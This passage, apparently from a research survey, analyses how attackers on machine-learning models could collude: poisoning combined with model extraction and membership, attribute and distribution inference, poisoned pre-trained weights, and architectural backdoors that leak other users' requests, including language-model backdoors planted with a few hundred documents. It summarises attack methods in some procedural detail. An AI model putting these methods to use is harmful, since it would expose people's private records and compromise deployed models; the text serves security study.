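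Even with a shared goal, the partners could disagree about who takes the risk. On a set of everyday photographs, Pang and colleagues increased the change to the image from zero to 35% of what evasion alone would need. One detector's success at flagging the altered images rose from 17% to 53%, while another's success at spotting the poisoning fell from 63% to 44%. A lone attacker can choose whichever balance gives the best overall chance, but when two people split the work, that choice also partly decides which of them gets caught.

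### Attackers who get in each other's way

Attackers who want the same wrong answer can still interfere with each other if they use different triggers. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues tested this in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021), using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each attacker added images marked with their own random pattern of coloured pixels, and all of them wanted the model to answer "bird".

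A single attacker succeeded 85% of the time. With two attackers, the success rates were 45% and 49%. With five, they ranged from 3% to 18%, roughly the same as random guessing among ten classes. In a similar test with two attackers and images of handwritten digits, success rates were 45% and 53% when both wanted the same answer, and 27% and 33% when they wanted different ones.

Some of this decline must come from the experiment's design. The attackers together always supplied 60% of the data, so each of the five attackers contributed a fifth as many images as the lone attacker. Datta and colleagues argue that more poison doesn't solve the problem. When one of the five doubled their poison rate, that attacker's success rose from 10% to 53%, but nobody else's exceeded 10%. When all five raised their rates to 90%, each succeeded only 7% to 8% of the time. However, the poison rate also controlled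 the trigger's size and density. At 90% the patterns covered most of each image, so this was not a clean test of whether more poisoned records would help.

Adding attackers has the opposite effect when they share a trigger. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) ran 875 experiments on backdoors in federated learning. Adding attackers with the same trigger increased the backdoor's success in every comparison, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. Each new attacker also increased the total amount of poison, unlike in Datta and colleagues' experiment, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a trigger. The results do suggest that another poisoner helps an attacker more when both train the model to do the same thing.

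In *Infighting in the Dark*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied interference between three attackers in federated learning who each wanted the model to give a different wrong answer and didn't know about the others. With a basic backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, one attacker succeeded almost every time and the other two almost never. The average success rate was 32%, and the gap between the best and worst attackers was 88 percentage points.

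According to Li and colleagues, this happens because images with crude triggers don't resemble genuine members of any class, so different attackers' triggers tend to activate many of the same neurons. Each attacker tries to train those neurons to produce a different answer, and the model learns the dominant attacker's answer.

The attackers can avoid this without talking to each other. In Li and colleagues' method, an attacker trains a small detector to distinguish triggered images from genuine images of the target class, then adjusts the trigger until the detector misclassifies triggered images as genuine. The model learns to process triggered images much like genuine ones, so separate attackers no longer compete for the same neurons. The three attackers' success rates then averaged 99.5%, with a gap of only 0.3 points. With five attackers, the average was still 98.5%.

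The earlier attack A3FL also averaged 99.5% in the undefended CIFAR-10 test, which weakens Li and colleagues' broader claim that earlier methods fail when attackers have different targets. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports successful backdoors from attackers who chose their triggers and targets independently. Interference therefore seems to be a weakness of some attacks rather than an unavoidable result of having several attackers, so a truce would be most useful to attackers with crude methods.

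A lone attacker can face the same kind of conflict, so two attackers with incompatible demands would not resolve it by acting as one. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who changes a model so that it misclassifies chosen images when it runs on particular hardware. The attack succeeded more than half the time with up to four target images, but became ineffective with more. Each image requires its own adjustment to the decision boundary, and the adjustments can conflict with each other or with the model's normal accuracy.

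### A poisoner and a model thief

Duddu and colleagues expected only one pair of attacks to be incompatible, poisoning followed by model extraction. They tested this pair on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each dataset, they trained a target model on 25,000 images and gave the thief another 25,000 to use as queries. The poisoner planted a backdoor triggered by a white square five pixels wide, in images 32 pixels wide.

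The thief sent between 2,500 and 25,000 images to the target and used its outputs to train a surrogate with a different architecture. Duddu and colleagues measured the accuracy of both models and the surrogate's fidelity on clean test images. The table below shows some of their results, as percentages.

| Images and poison rate | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy, 2,500 queries | Surrogate's fidelity, 2,500 queries | Surrogate's accuracy, 25,000 queries | Surrogate's fidelity, 25,000 queries |
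|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 87.4 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 85.9 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 78.2 | 75.3 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 74.7 | 73.0 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 62.2 | 47.0 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 33.7 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 40.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 30.4 | 29.8 | 35.3 | 31.7 | 37.5 |

Poisoning left the thief with a less useful model. On CIFAR-10, 5% poison lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 7 points when the thief had 25,000 queries. When the thief had few queries, the same poison rate lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, and the surrogate was slightly more faithful to the target. A thief with few queries makes a poor copy anyway, so a worse original makes less difference.

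Duddu and colleagues conclude that poisoning makes extraction less effective. But poisoning also lowered the target's own accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62% to 34%, and a copy of an inaccurate model is usually inaccurate too. Relative to the target, the surrogate did better under poisoning. With 25,000 queries, it reached 90% of the target's accuracy when the target was clean and 103% when the target was poisoned.

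Fidelity seems like a fairer measure, but it also fell sharply. It would probably have fallen somewhat even without poison, because a target's mistakes are harder to copy than its correct answers.

A rough calculation suggests that the target's lower accuracy could explain most of the lost fidelity. Suppose a surrogate reproduces 95% of a target's correct answers and 21% of its mistakes, the lower ends of the ranges for Oliynyk and colleagues' best copies. On CIFAR-100, its expected fidelity would be 67% for the clean target and 46% for the target with 5% poison, compared with measured values of 67% and 40%. The calculation therefore predicts about 21 of the 26 points lost. On CIFAR-10, it predicts a loss of about 7 points, slightly more than the measured 5. These are only estimates because the two studies used different models, but they leave little of the loss to be explained by a longer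 tail.

The test images were also poorly suited to detecting an effect of tail length. CIFAR's classes are equally common and the test images had no trigger, so the experiment didn't measure how well the surrogate handled rare records. Duddu and colleagues could separate the two explanations by training a clean target with the same low accuracy, for example by stopping its training early, and extracting it the same way.

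#### How much poison did they use?

The text gives poisoning rates of 0.05% to 0.2%, but the table of results gives 5% to 20%. Of the 25,000 training images, 0.05% is about a dozen and 5% is 1,250. A dozen images seem unlikely to have halved the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy, so the table is probably right. Perhaps somebody added a percent sign to fractions such as 0.05 in the text.

Duddu and colleagues also write that they chose low rates to avoid a significant loss of accuracy, but this doesn't match their results. A successful backdoor should leave the model's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, but the effect of this one was more like that of an attack meant to ruin accuracy. They checked that the backdoor worked but didn't publish its success rate.

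Most of the damage appeared as poison rose from zero to 5%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy then barely changed up to 15% and fell another three points at 20%. If poison alone caused the damage, one might expect it to build up more steadily. Some other difference between the clean and poisoned runs could be responsible, although the published results don't show one.

#### Was this a test of collusion?

In this experiment, Duddu and colleagues used a standard backdoor that wasn't designed to help the thief, then checked whether it had made extraction easier or harder. But they describe train-test collusion as involving a poisoner who adapts the attack to the partner's needs. A stronger test would let the poisoner search for records that make the model easier to copy while keeping it accurate enough to be worth stealing.

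The results show that a thief shouldn't want to work with this particular poisoner. But this finding depends on the poisoner's goal, and the experiment tested only one, so a poisoner with a different goal might still help a thief.

### What would each attacker get out of it?

Compatible goals make collusion possible, but each attacker also needs a reason to take part. Duddu and colleagues suggest that attackers might split the cost of queries or sell information in a marketplace. They compare these arrangements to the sale of stolen data for identity theft and to cryptocurrency schemes in which one person inflates a price and others profit.

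Sharing queries saves two attackers more when more of the queries are useful to both. If one attacker needs q₁ queries, the other needs q₂, and s of these are useful to both, then together they need q₁ + q₂ − s. At a price of c per query, they save cs. If the dosing company charged one cent per query, the largest extraction in the experiment above would cost only $250. A partner who supplied a third of the useful queries would save the thief about $83, which hardly seems worth finding and trusting an accomplice. Sharing matters more if queries are expensive or if the service limits how many each client can send.

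Selling results avoids some of this coordination, but buyers need to know what they are getting. A seller can easily demonstrate a backdoor trigger by changing the model's answer on an input the buyer chooses. A buyer can test a stolen model by comparing some of its answers with the target's. A list of supposed training members is much harder to check, because a buyer who already knew who was in the training data would have no reason to pay for the list. Reconstructed records are also hard to check, since they may look realistic and still be wrong.

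The poisoner also has to keep people who haven't paid from benefiting. A trigger can be kept secret until someone buys it, but poisoning that makes a model leak more private data may help anyone who tries an inference attack, including people who had no part in the scheme. The poisoner could demand payment beforehand, but then the client would have to trust that the poison will work and that the company will use the model.

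Buyers might also want to be the only ones with a trigger, since heavy use could attract attention. The seller can promise this, but the buyer can't easily check. Lian and colleagues found that splitting the trigger among several attackers generally doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't make them depend on one another. When each attacker in federated learning trained the model on a different piece of the trigger, the best single piece typically had 86% of the full trigger's success rate. None of the models required all the pieces, so a partner could often use the backdoor alone.

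Working with a partner increases the risk of exposure. If two attackers each have an independent 5% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. An attacker who gains only slightly from collusion may reasonably decide to work alone.

Criminals sometimes divide the work of abusing AI services. In February 2025 Microsoft named several alleged members of a network it calls Storm-2139. It said the network used exposed customer credentials to enter generative AI services, altered what those services could do and resold access. "Creators" built the tools, "providers" adapted and supplied them, and "users" generated prohibited material, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft also said that after its court filings became public, suspected members contacted its lawyers to blame others in the network.

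Storm-2139 fits the comparison with access brokers fairly well. An access broker breaks into computer systems and sells access to other criminals, who don't need to know how to break in themselves. Storm-2139 had a similar division of skills, and the accusations among its suspected members suggest that exposure strains such arrangements. Microsoft was suing the people it described, though, so its account is one side's allegation.

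The case gives less support to the kinds of collusion in Duddu and colleagues' framework. The network's members traded credentials and tools, whereas the framework covers using the outcome of one attack on a model to improve another. A buyer without working credentials can't use the service at all, but a membership inference attacker who already has an account can at least try the attack alone, so has less reason to pay a partner. Duddu and colleagues write that colluding attackers "already exist in practice", but their examples come from cryptocurrency and ordinary cybercrime.

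### Is collusion different from one stronger attacker?

Cryptographers often avoid the question of who helps whom by assuming that one attacker controls all the dishonest parties. This attacker has all their knowledge and abilities. A system that is secure against this attacker is also secure against the separate parties, because the single attacker could carry out any plan they made.

The same argument applies to machine learning. If A and B are the resources of two attackers, then

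best attack by a pair with A and B ≤ best attack by one attacker with A ∪ B

The inequality holds only if the single attacker can contribute the clinic's records, use the client's account and send as many queries as the two combined. A defender who tests the dosing model against such an attacker doesn't have to guess whether the clinic and client trust each other.

Liu and colleagues also give several attacks to one person. They leave out training-time attacks because they assume that the attacker has no access to training, and model extraction because it essentially turns black-box access into white-box access. Their attacker therefore combines the abilities of several clients, but not those of a clinic and a client.

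Lian and colleagues provide evidence that the number of attackers may matter less than their combined resources. Earlier researchers had reported that four attackers who each trained a model on one piece of a trigger did better than one attacker with the whole trigger, but the four also submitted more poisoned updates. When Lian and colleagues let a single attacker inject poison four times in one set of experiments, its success rate came within 6.1 percentage points of the four attackers' rate. None of the 19 main studies they reviewed had compared attackers using split triggers with the same number of attackers using the full trigger.

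Experiments on collusion between different attacks can have a similar problem. When Duddu and colleagues tested whether model extraction helps distribution inference, both attackers had black-box access to the target, so the attacker doing the inference could have extracted the model too, given enough queries. The comparison showed that extraction was useful without showing whether a second attacker added anything. A fairer test would compare the pair against a single attacker who has both query budgets.

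It is still useful to study the attackers separately because real partners may share very little. A hospital employee with a list of training patients might confirm one name for a client but refuse to hand over the list. If we merge them into one attacker, that attacker can look up every patient and no longer needs membership inference. Treating them as one attacker is a safe assumption for someone designing a defence, but it would greatly exaggerate what the client is likely to learn.

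Unlike a single attacker, two attackers may also have to bargain. If two people carried out Pang and colleagues' combined attack, the best plan might require a larger change to the image, putting the evasion attacker at greater risk. That attacker could demand payment or refuse. A pair may therefore settle for a weaker attack or fail to agree.

If researchers model two colluding clients as one person with one account, they may underestimate the threat, because two accounts make suspicious queries easier to hide. The modelled attacker needs to have both accounts as well as both query budgets.

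A combined profile of the clinic and the client would list the roles, goals and knowledge of both, but it would not show which of them can do what, which someone trying to break up the partnership needs to know. The company might not be able to identify the dishonest client among thousands of hospitals, but it could still ask where each clinic's records came from.

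## What does influence over training add?

A client of the dosing model can normally use only what the model reveals about its training data. A partner with influence over training can make the model reveal more. The table below lists four degrees of influence, from weakest to strongest, and what the client must still contribute at each.

| What the first attacker controls | What the second attacker still needs |
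|---|---|
| A few training records | The target's record or something close to it, details of the poison, and query access |
| A large share of the training data | Records to test, or examples from the group of interest, plus query access and usually some shadow models |
| The pre-trained weights | Candidate records and the finished model's scores or, for reconstruction, its parameters |
| The architecture | The trigger, and a request that the server processes together with the victim's |

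In nearly all of the experiments below, a single attacker does the work of both partners. The results show what two attackers could achieve if they shared the right information in time.

### A few records

The idea of poisoning a model to expose individual people's records comes from Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*. They took it from cryptography, where an attacker who can alter a secret message can sometimes use that ability to read it. They asked whether someone who can write to a training set can also read other people's entries in it, and set up the question as a game:

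1. A challenger draws a training set D and secretly picks a target z from a set of possibilities U.
2. The attacker, without knowing z, hands over a poisoned dataset.
3. The challenger trains a model on D, z and the poison together.
4. The attacker queries the model and guesses z.

For membership inference, U contains two possibilities, a particular record or no record. For attribute inference, it contains versions of one record that differ in the hidden attribute, and for inferring a secret number, it contains every value the number could take. The attacker acts once before training and once after. The first step requires no access to the model and the second requires no access to the data, so a clinic could carry out the first and a client the second.

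Submitting extra copies of the target patient's record would make membership inference harder for the clinic, because the copies would make the model confident about the patient whether or not the original record was there. Both probabilities in the memorisation formula given earlier would rise towards one, and the difference between them would shrink. The poisoner instead needs to make the model's answer depend on the one record that might be missing.

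#### A record that breaks a tie

Tramèr and colleagues show how to do this perfectly for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the k training records most similar to an input and gives the majority answer among them. Suppose k is three, the possible answers are "low dose" and "high dose", and the client wants to know about a patient whose correct answer is "low". The clinic adds two exact copies of the patient's record, one labelled "low" and one labelled "high", and a slightly altered copy labelled "high".

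| Is the patient in the training data? | Three nearest records | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Patient (low), exact copy (low), exact copy (high) | Low |
| No | Exact copy (low), exact copy (high), altered copy (high) | High |

One query is therefore enough. For any odd k, the poisoner adds k − 1 exact copies, half with each label, and one altered copy with the wrong label. The method works as long as no other training record is as close to the patient's record as the altered copy is.

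The clinic's poisoning can create a leak where there was none. The patient may be in the middle of a large cluster of similar patients who all take the low dose. Without poisoning, removing that patient's record would then change none of the classifier's answers, so the client could not learn whether the record was there, however many queries it made.

#### Neural networks

A neural network doesn't count votes, and its training involves chance, so one record rarely decides an answer by itself. Tramèr and colleagues instead exploited the fact that membership inference works best on outliers. They added several copies of the target with the same wrong label, so that the network learns to mislabel the target. If the genuine record is also in the training data, it becomes an outlier and noticeably shifts the network's output towards the correct label.

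One example was a photograph of a ship. Without poisoning, the models' confidence in "ship" was between 99.99% and 100% if they had trained on the photograph, and between 99.98% and 100% if they hadn't. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had also trained on the original, and at most 2.4% for those that hadn't. Both groups of poisoned models misclassified the ship, but a confidence above 2.4% now showed that a model had trained on the original.

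The experiments tested 250 targets from CIFAR-10 using LiRA with 128 models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, adding eight mislabelled copies of each target to the training data raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised it from 22% to 69%. Poisoning also reduced the share of non-members that an attacker would wrongly identify as members when finding half of the CIFAR-10 members, from 24% to 0.05%.

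Eight copies of one target image make up about 0.03% of each model's training data, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 250 targets at once, which added 2,000 mislabelled images to about 25,000 genuine ones. With up to 4,000 mislabelled images, the models' accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. The budget per target still seems a fair measure of what the attack needs, because they got similar results with only 50 targets and found no extra leakage about other images. They did not require the poison to look natural, though, and a company that checked for repeated patients with contradictory doses might well find it.

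Being ordinary protects people less when a poisoner targets them. Tramèr and colleagues picked the 5% of images that were hardest to attack and added four mislabelled copies of each. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack's true-positive rate rose from 0.1%, which is no better than guessing, to 43%. For the easiest 5% of images, the rate was already 73%, and poisoning changed it little. Poisoning is therefore useful to a pair of attackers interested in one particular person, because that person is probably not an outlier.

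The effect of poisoning on membership inference depends on the poisoner's aim, as it did for model extraction. *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks? (2023)* reports that backdoors affect membership inference less than poisoning aimed at the target records does. So a clinic that plants a backdoor for one buyer doesn't necessarily help another buyer identify patients.

#### What the client has to know

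The client and the clinic both need the target's record before training begins, so the clinic cannot give this kind of help to a client who becomes interested in a patient only after the company has released the model.

Neither partner needs the exact record. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack using a similar image, often of the same object from another angle, for both the poisoning and the queries. They then guessed whether the target image was in the training data. With four poisoned copies, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. Two photographs of one car are probably more alike than two hospitals' records of one patient, so the result may not carry over to the dosing model.

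Poisoning also saves the client a lot of computation. LiRA normally needs shadow models because a confidence of 99% might be high for one image and low for another. Heavy poisoning pushes the model's confidence on all the targets into a similar range, so the client can use a single cut-off. With 16 copies per target and no shadow models, the true-positive rate was 43%, compared with 0.1% for the same attack without poison. This might matter most to a client without the computing power to train even one shadow model.

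An outsider who doesn't know about the poison might do worse than if the model hadn't been poisoned. They would expect a confidence of nearly 100% in the ship whether or not the model had trained on it, so they would probably take 20% as a sign that it hadn't, when it actually indicates that it had. Poisoners who target individual records may therefore have less trouble with people who benefit without paying, since a client has to know which records the poisoner chose and roughly what confidence to expect.

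#### Hidden attributes and secret numbers

For attribute inference, the poisoner doesn't know which version of the target's record is real, so Tramèr and colleagues mislabelled both versions equally often. The real one then stands out against its poisoned copies. They tested this on the Adult dataset, demographic data from a US census that is often used to train models to predict income. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, 16 poisoned copies raised the share of women the attack correctly identified from 1% to 30%.

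The unpoisoned attack did worse than a simple guess from the person's other details, such as occupation and marital status. So a client working alone learned nothing extra from the model in this test, and the attack became useful only with the poisoner's help. But when the attackers inferred whether people were married, even the poisoned attack did worse than the simple guess at false-positive rates above 5%.

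Language models have no labels to falsify, but an attacker can poison their training text. Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text, with an inserted passage ending in a random six-digit number. The poisoner added the same passage 64 times with zeros in place of the number. The model then gave the zeros a very high probability and every other continuation a low one, which made the real number's influence easier to see. The attacker then ranked all million possible numbers. Poisoning reduced the median number of guesses needed to reach the right one from 9,018 to 230.

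That result depends on the attacker also choosing the passage before the secret. An odd passage, such as random tokens, makes whatever follows it easier to extract. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that an attacker might control this passage by designing the template in which people enter their details, or by sending someone a message just before that person writes down a secret.

Their results also show how much the 64 sentences achieved without this second power. They measured the leak as

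exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed. Average exposure was 7.4 bits without poisoning, 9.2 with the repeated sentences alone, and 11.4 when the attacker also chose the passage. The sentences alone therefore reduced the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5, much less than the factor of 39 based on the medians.

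Poisoning again reduced the computation the client needed. Exposure was 3.1 bits without poisoning or shadow models. Shadow models alone raised it to 7.4 bits and poisoning alone raised it to 7.3, so either could replace the other. Poisoning helped only if the client knew at least eight tokens, or about six English words, of the text before the secret.

### When the client sees only labels

Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on neural-network classifiers use the model's confidence scores, but many services return only a decision, such as whether a bank has approved a loan. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) combined Tramèr and colleagues' poison with an existing membership inference attack that needs only labels. Adding the poison reduced the attack's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from about 1% to zero.

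In the ship example, 16 mislabelled copies leave the models with little confidence in "ship" whether or not they trained on the photograph. The client gets the same wrong label either way and can't see whether that confidence is 20% or 2%. To help this client, the poisoner has to add just enough copies that the model labels the target correctly if it trained on the genuine record and incorrectly if it didn't. That number varies by record.

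Chaudhari and colleagues find it by rehearsal:

1. The poisoner trains several shadow models without the target and measures their average confidence in the correct label.
2. If the average is above a threshold, such as 15%, the poisoner adds one mislabelled copy and trains the models again.
3. The poisoner stops when the average falls below the threshold or the number of copies reaches a limit.

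The attacker does not need to rehearse with models trained on the target. Those models tend to lose confidence more slowly, so models trained without the target start making the mistake first.

The client then queries the target and 64 slightly altered versions of it that shadow models treat much like the original. The share of these versions that the real model gets wrong serves as a rough substitute for the missing confidence score.

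At a 1% false-positive rate, this attack found 22.8% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3% for the best earlier label-only attack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 52.5% and 3.6%. The earlier attack also needed about 2,500 queries per target. The poisoner added an average of 1.4 copies per target on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, where many targets needed none. When the poisoner instead added the same number of copies for every CIFAR-10 target, the attack found at most 8.1% of members.

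A weaker client thus needs a more capable poisoner. With the default settings, the poisoner has to train 112 shadow models on data from the same distribution to prepare a batch of targets. A clinic that knows one patient's record but has no computing power could help a client who sees scores, but would quite likely harm one who sees only labels. Duddu and colleagues' matching rule gives "yes" for poisoning and membership inference in both cases.

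### A large share of the data

Someone who controls much of the training data can expose people without knowing in advance who they are. Tramèr and colleagues imagined two hospitals that pool their records to train a model. If one hospital gives all its records the same wrong label, most of the other hospital's patients become exceptions.

In a test on CIFAR-10, each side contributed 12,500 images. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 9% of the honest side's images without poisoning and 16% with it. Poisoning also cut the false-positive rate needed to identify half of those images from 24% to 3%. The attack works even if the hospitals use cryptography to hide their records from each other during training, because the dishonest hospital follows the training procedure and poisons only the data it contributes.

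The gain is much smaller than when the targets are chosen in advance, and it requires far more of the poisoner. However, the client can decide whom to check after the model's release. It still needs a record for each person it wants to check, and in this experiment it also needed shadow models trained with the same poison.

#### Learning about a whole group

Distribution inference better suits a partner with a moderate share of the data, since the pair doesn't need anyone's individual record. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) was the first paper to use poisoning for distribution inference. In one of its examples, a group of small companies pool their emails to train a spam filter. A dishonest member wants to know whether the other companies' emails are mostly negative in tone, which might suggest that business is going badly.

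The poisoner adds records that change the model's answer for certain inputs only if the property is rare. If the property is common, the genuine records outweigh the poison and the answer stays the same. The client can tell the two cases apart from labels alone, and the poisoner doesn't need to see the honest companies' data. In experiments on census records and on emails from the energy company Enron, Chase and colleagues distinguished higher from lower frequencies more than 90% of the time by poisoning 9–10% of the data.

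One test used an added attribute whose random values were unrelated to the model's task. An earlier attack with access to the model's parameters guessed the attribute's frequency barely better than chance, while the poisoning attack was almost always right with 5–10% poison. Influence over training helped more here than full access to the finished model, because a model may contain no trace of an attribute irrelevant to its task unless poisoning introduces one.

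*SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) reduced both the poison and the computation. Suppose the company trains on 10,000 patients, those with a certain heart defect always take the low dose, and the client wants to know whether 1% or 3.5% of the patients have the defect. The clinic adds 40 patients with the defect and labels them "high". If about 100 genuine patients have the defect, 40 of the 140 records with it are labeled "high", so the model should give "high" a probability of about 29% for such patients. If about 350 have it, the probability should be only about 10%.

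Their general formula describes how the odds of the wrong answer change for members of the group who should get the usual answer:

odds after poisoning = r + (1 + r) × odds before, where r = p / (π(1 − p)t)

Here p is the share of the training data that is poison, t is the share of genuine records that belong to the group, and π is the share of the group with the usual label. The quantity r is the number of poisoned records for each genuine record with that label. In the example, r is about 0.4 if the defect is rare and 0.11 if it is more common. The formula assumes that the model's confidence matches the proportions in its training data. Real models only approximate this, but the formula's predictions were close to the measured values in two tests.

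On census data, SNAP distinguished 1% from 3.5% with 96% accuracy using the same 0.4% poison rate. With 3% poison, it was 91% accurate at telling whether 30% or 50% of the people were women, compared with 57% for the previous best attack. SNAP also ran 56.5 times faster on this dataset, because it needed at most four shadow models for each possible answer, while earlier attacks needed hundreds or thousands.

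The client needs the model's scores and some example records from the group. It also needs to know how the company trains its models and on how many records, or to have a partner who knows this. If the client sees only labels, the poisoner faces the same problem as in membership inference: the poison has to change the model's answer in the rarer case but not in the other, and too much poison changes it in both.

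SNAP also supports the view that poisoning helps distribution inference by sharpening differences between datasets, not between subgroups. The same 40 poisoned records have different effects because the two possible datasets contain different numbers of genuine patient records to outweigh them.

### A number of records or a share of the data?

Some of these budgets are absolute numbers and others are percentages, a difference that matters a great deal when the training data is large. The type of budget seems to depend on what the poison has to outweigh. A poisoner who targets one patient is working against a single genuine record, so a few copies may be enough in a dataset of any size, provided that few other patients closely resemble the target. Measuring a group means working against all of its records, so if the company doubles its dataset and the group grows with it, the poisoner must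 also double the poison to keep r the same.

SNAP's results fit this explanation. Its attack needed at most eight poisoned records to determine with over 95% accuracy whether a small group was in the training data at all, and those records had few or no genuine ones to outweigh.

There is direct evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model can stay constant as models grow. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so a poisoner's share of the data can shrink greatly without making the backdoor fail.

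These attacks planted backdoors, so they don't show that 250 documents, or any fixed number, would expose a private record in a large model. It seems plausible that a fixed number would be enough for a secret that follows a distinctive passage, since adding billions of unrelated words wouldn't add any genuine continuations of that passage. But Tramèr and colleagues' 64 sentences made up about 0.3% of a very small dataset, and a model trained on a secret that appears once among billions of words may not memorize it well enough for the poison to expose it.

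### The pre-trained weights

Companies often fine-tune a pre-trained model that somebody else has published, which means they train it further on their own data. A dishonest provider can prepare the pre-trained weights so that the fine-tuned model leaks the company's data. Unlike the clinic, the provider never touches that data, and the attack can work even when the company's records are clean.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tested this for membership inference in *Privacy Backdoors*. The provider needs a list of candidate records. It trains the model both to work well on ordinary data, so that people will want to use it, and to have an abnormal loss, or error, on the candidates. For the image model CLIP, they made the loss on the candidates very high. Fine-tuning then lowered it sharply for the candidates in the company's data and much less for the others.

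This was less effective for language models, so Wen and colleagues did the opposite and made the model memorise all the candidates beforehand. Fine-tuning reinforces the candidates that appear in the company's data, while the model gradually forgets the rest. The timing differs from the failed plan of adding correct copies to the dataset. Those copies are present throughout training, so they maintain the model's memory whether or not the genuine record is there. When the attacker poisons the weights instead, the copies are gone by the time the company starts fine-tuning, and only a genuine record can maintain the memory.

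The table below shows the percentage of members the attack found at a 1% false-positive rate. The second and third rows come from tests in which Wen and colleagues inserted personal details into other text.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary weights | Poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 18.8 | 50.3 |
| Wikipedia text with personal details from a privacy dataset | 4.9 | 87.4 |
| Medical notes with invented patients and rare diseases | 2.4 | 93.3 |

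Fine-tuned ImageNet models were almost exactly as accurate with poisoned weights as without them, so a company that checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the poisoning. In the Wikipedia test, each inserted record appeared ten times, which makes memorisation easier than for a patient whose record appears once. The attack on unpoisoned weights had the same advantage but still found few members.

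The client needs candidate records and scores from the finished model, but it doesn't need the model's parameters or any part in the fine-tuning. When Wen and colleagues limited the client to scores for the five most likely next tokens, as some commercial services do, it still found 44.8% of members, compared with 2.8% without the poison.

Neither partner controls how the company fine-tunes the model, and the company's choice of method can make the attack much less effective. With LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, the attack found 32.6% of members. When Wen and colleagues combined LoRA with weights stored at very low numerical precision, the attack found only 4.9%. A provider who publishes a model for anyone to download can't know which method each company will choose.

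Poisoned weights are also harder to reserve for paying customers. The attack found about 66% of members among similar records that weren't on the provider's list. (Wen and colleagues print this as 0.664%, apparently in error, since the same sentence prints the table's 87.4% as 0.874%.) An outsider with similar records might therefore benefit without contacting the provider. The client can also test some people who weren't on the list.

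A client with white-box access to the finished model may not need a list of candidate records. According to Wen and colleagues, Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that a provider can alter pre-trained weights to guarantee that some fine-tuning records can be reconstructed. The client then learns the contents of records it has never seen. This is another exception to the expectation that strong recipients gain less from a partner, because the client needs access to the parameters to use the provider's help.

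### The training code and the architecture

An attacker who controls part of the training code doesn't have to rely on how models learn. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which such code hid the training data inside the finished model. The client then mostly has to decode the data, which requires knowing where the code put it and having enough access to read it. Shadow models or an estimate of the training distribution would not help.

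Changes to the architecture can expose the data of people who were never in the training set. To use hardware efficiently, a server often collects several users' requests into a batch and runs them through the model together. The model should keep the requests separate. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added a few operations to language models. These operations break the separation when one request in the batch contains a trigger.

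They describe three attacks. In the first, the client receives a copy of another user's answer. In the second, the other user receives an answer the client chose. These two attacks copy data directly from one place in the batch to another, so they work every time the trigger activates them. Neither reveals the other user's question, because the model has already converted it into internal values by the time the backdoor acts.

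The third attack gets round this by pushing the model's internal values in a direction that makes it repeat the question before answering. Küchler and colleagues tested it on three models with two to eight billion parameters. In one version of the attack, with the best choice of layer, the models repeated the question 88% to 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. The choice of layer mattered a lot for Google's Gemma, where the rate was as low as 7% in other layers, but an attacker can try them all before releasing the model.

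This client needs only the trigger, an account, and a request that lands in the same batch as somebody else's, which is less than any of the others need. Targeting a particular victim is hard because the client doesn't choose who shares its batch, so Küchler and colleagues think the attack is better suited to eavesdropping on whoever does. They expect the main danger to come from people who convert or fine-tune popular models and republish them, not from employees of the large AI companies, whose colleagues review their code.

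This kind of help doesn't fit well into Duddu and colleagues' framework. They mention architectural backdoors only in passing, and they leave out the model's capacity because someone would notice a change, a reason that doesn't apply to a few operations that copy data. The framework's factors describe how well a model learns and what an attacker knows, whereas this backdoor gives the client a direct channel to another user's data. The list of attacks doesn't quite cover it either, because data reconstruction there means recovering training records, not another user's current question.

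Sometimes the channel exists without an accomplice. Küchler and colleagues examined 1,680 publicly available model files and found 269 in which one user's input can influence another's output, because a common compression technique sets its numerical range from the whole batch. They think this leak would be difficult to exploit. A client who wanted a reliable channel would still need an accomplice to build it.

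## How much does access to the model change?

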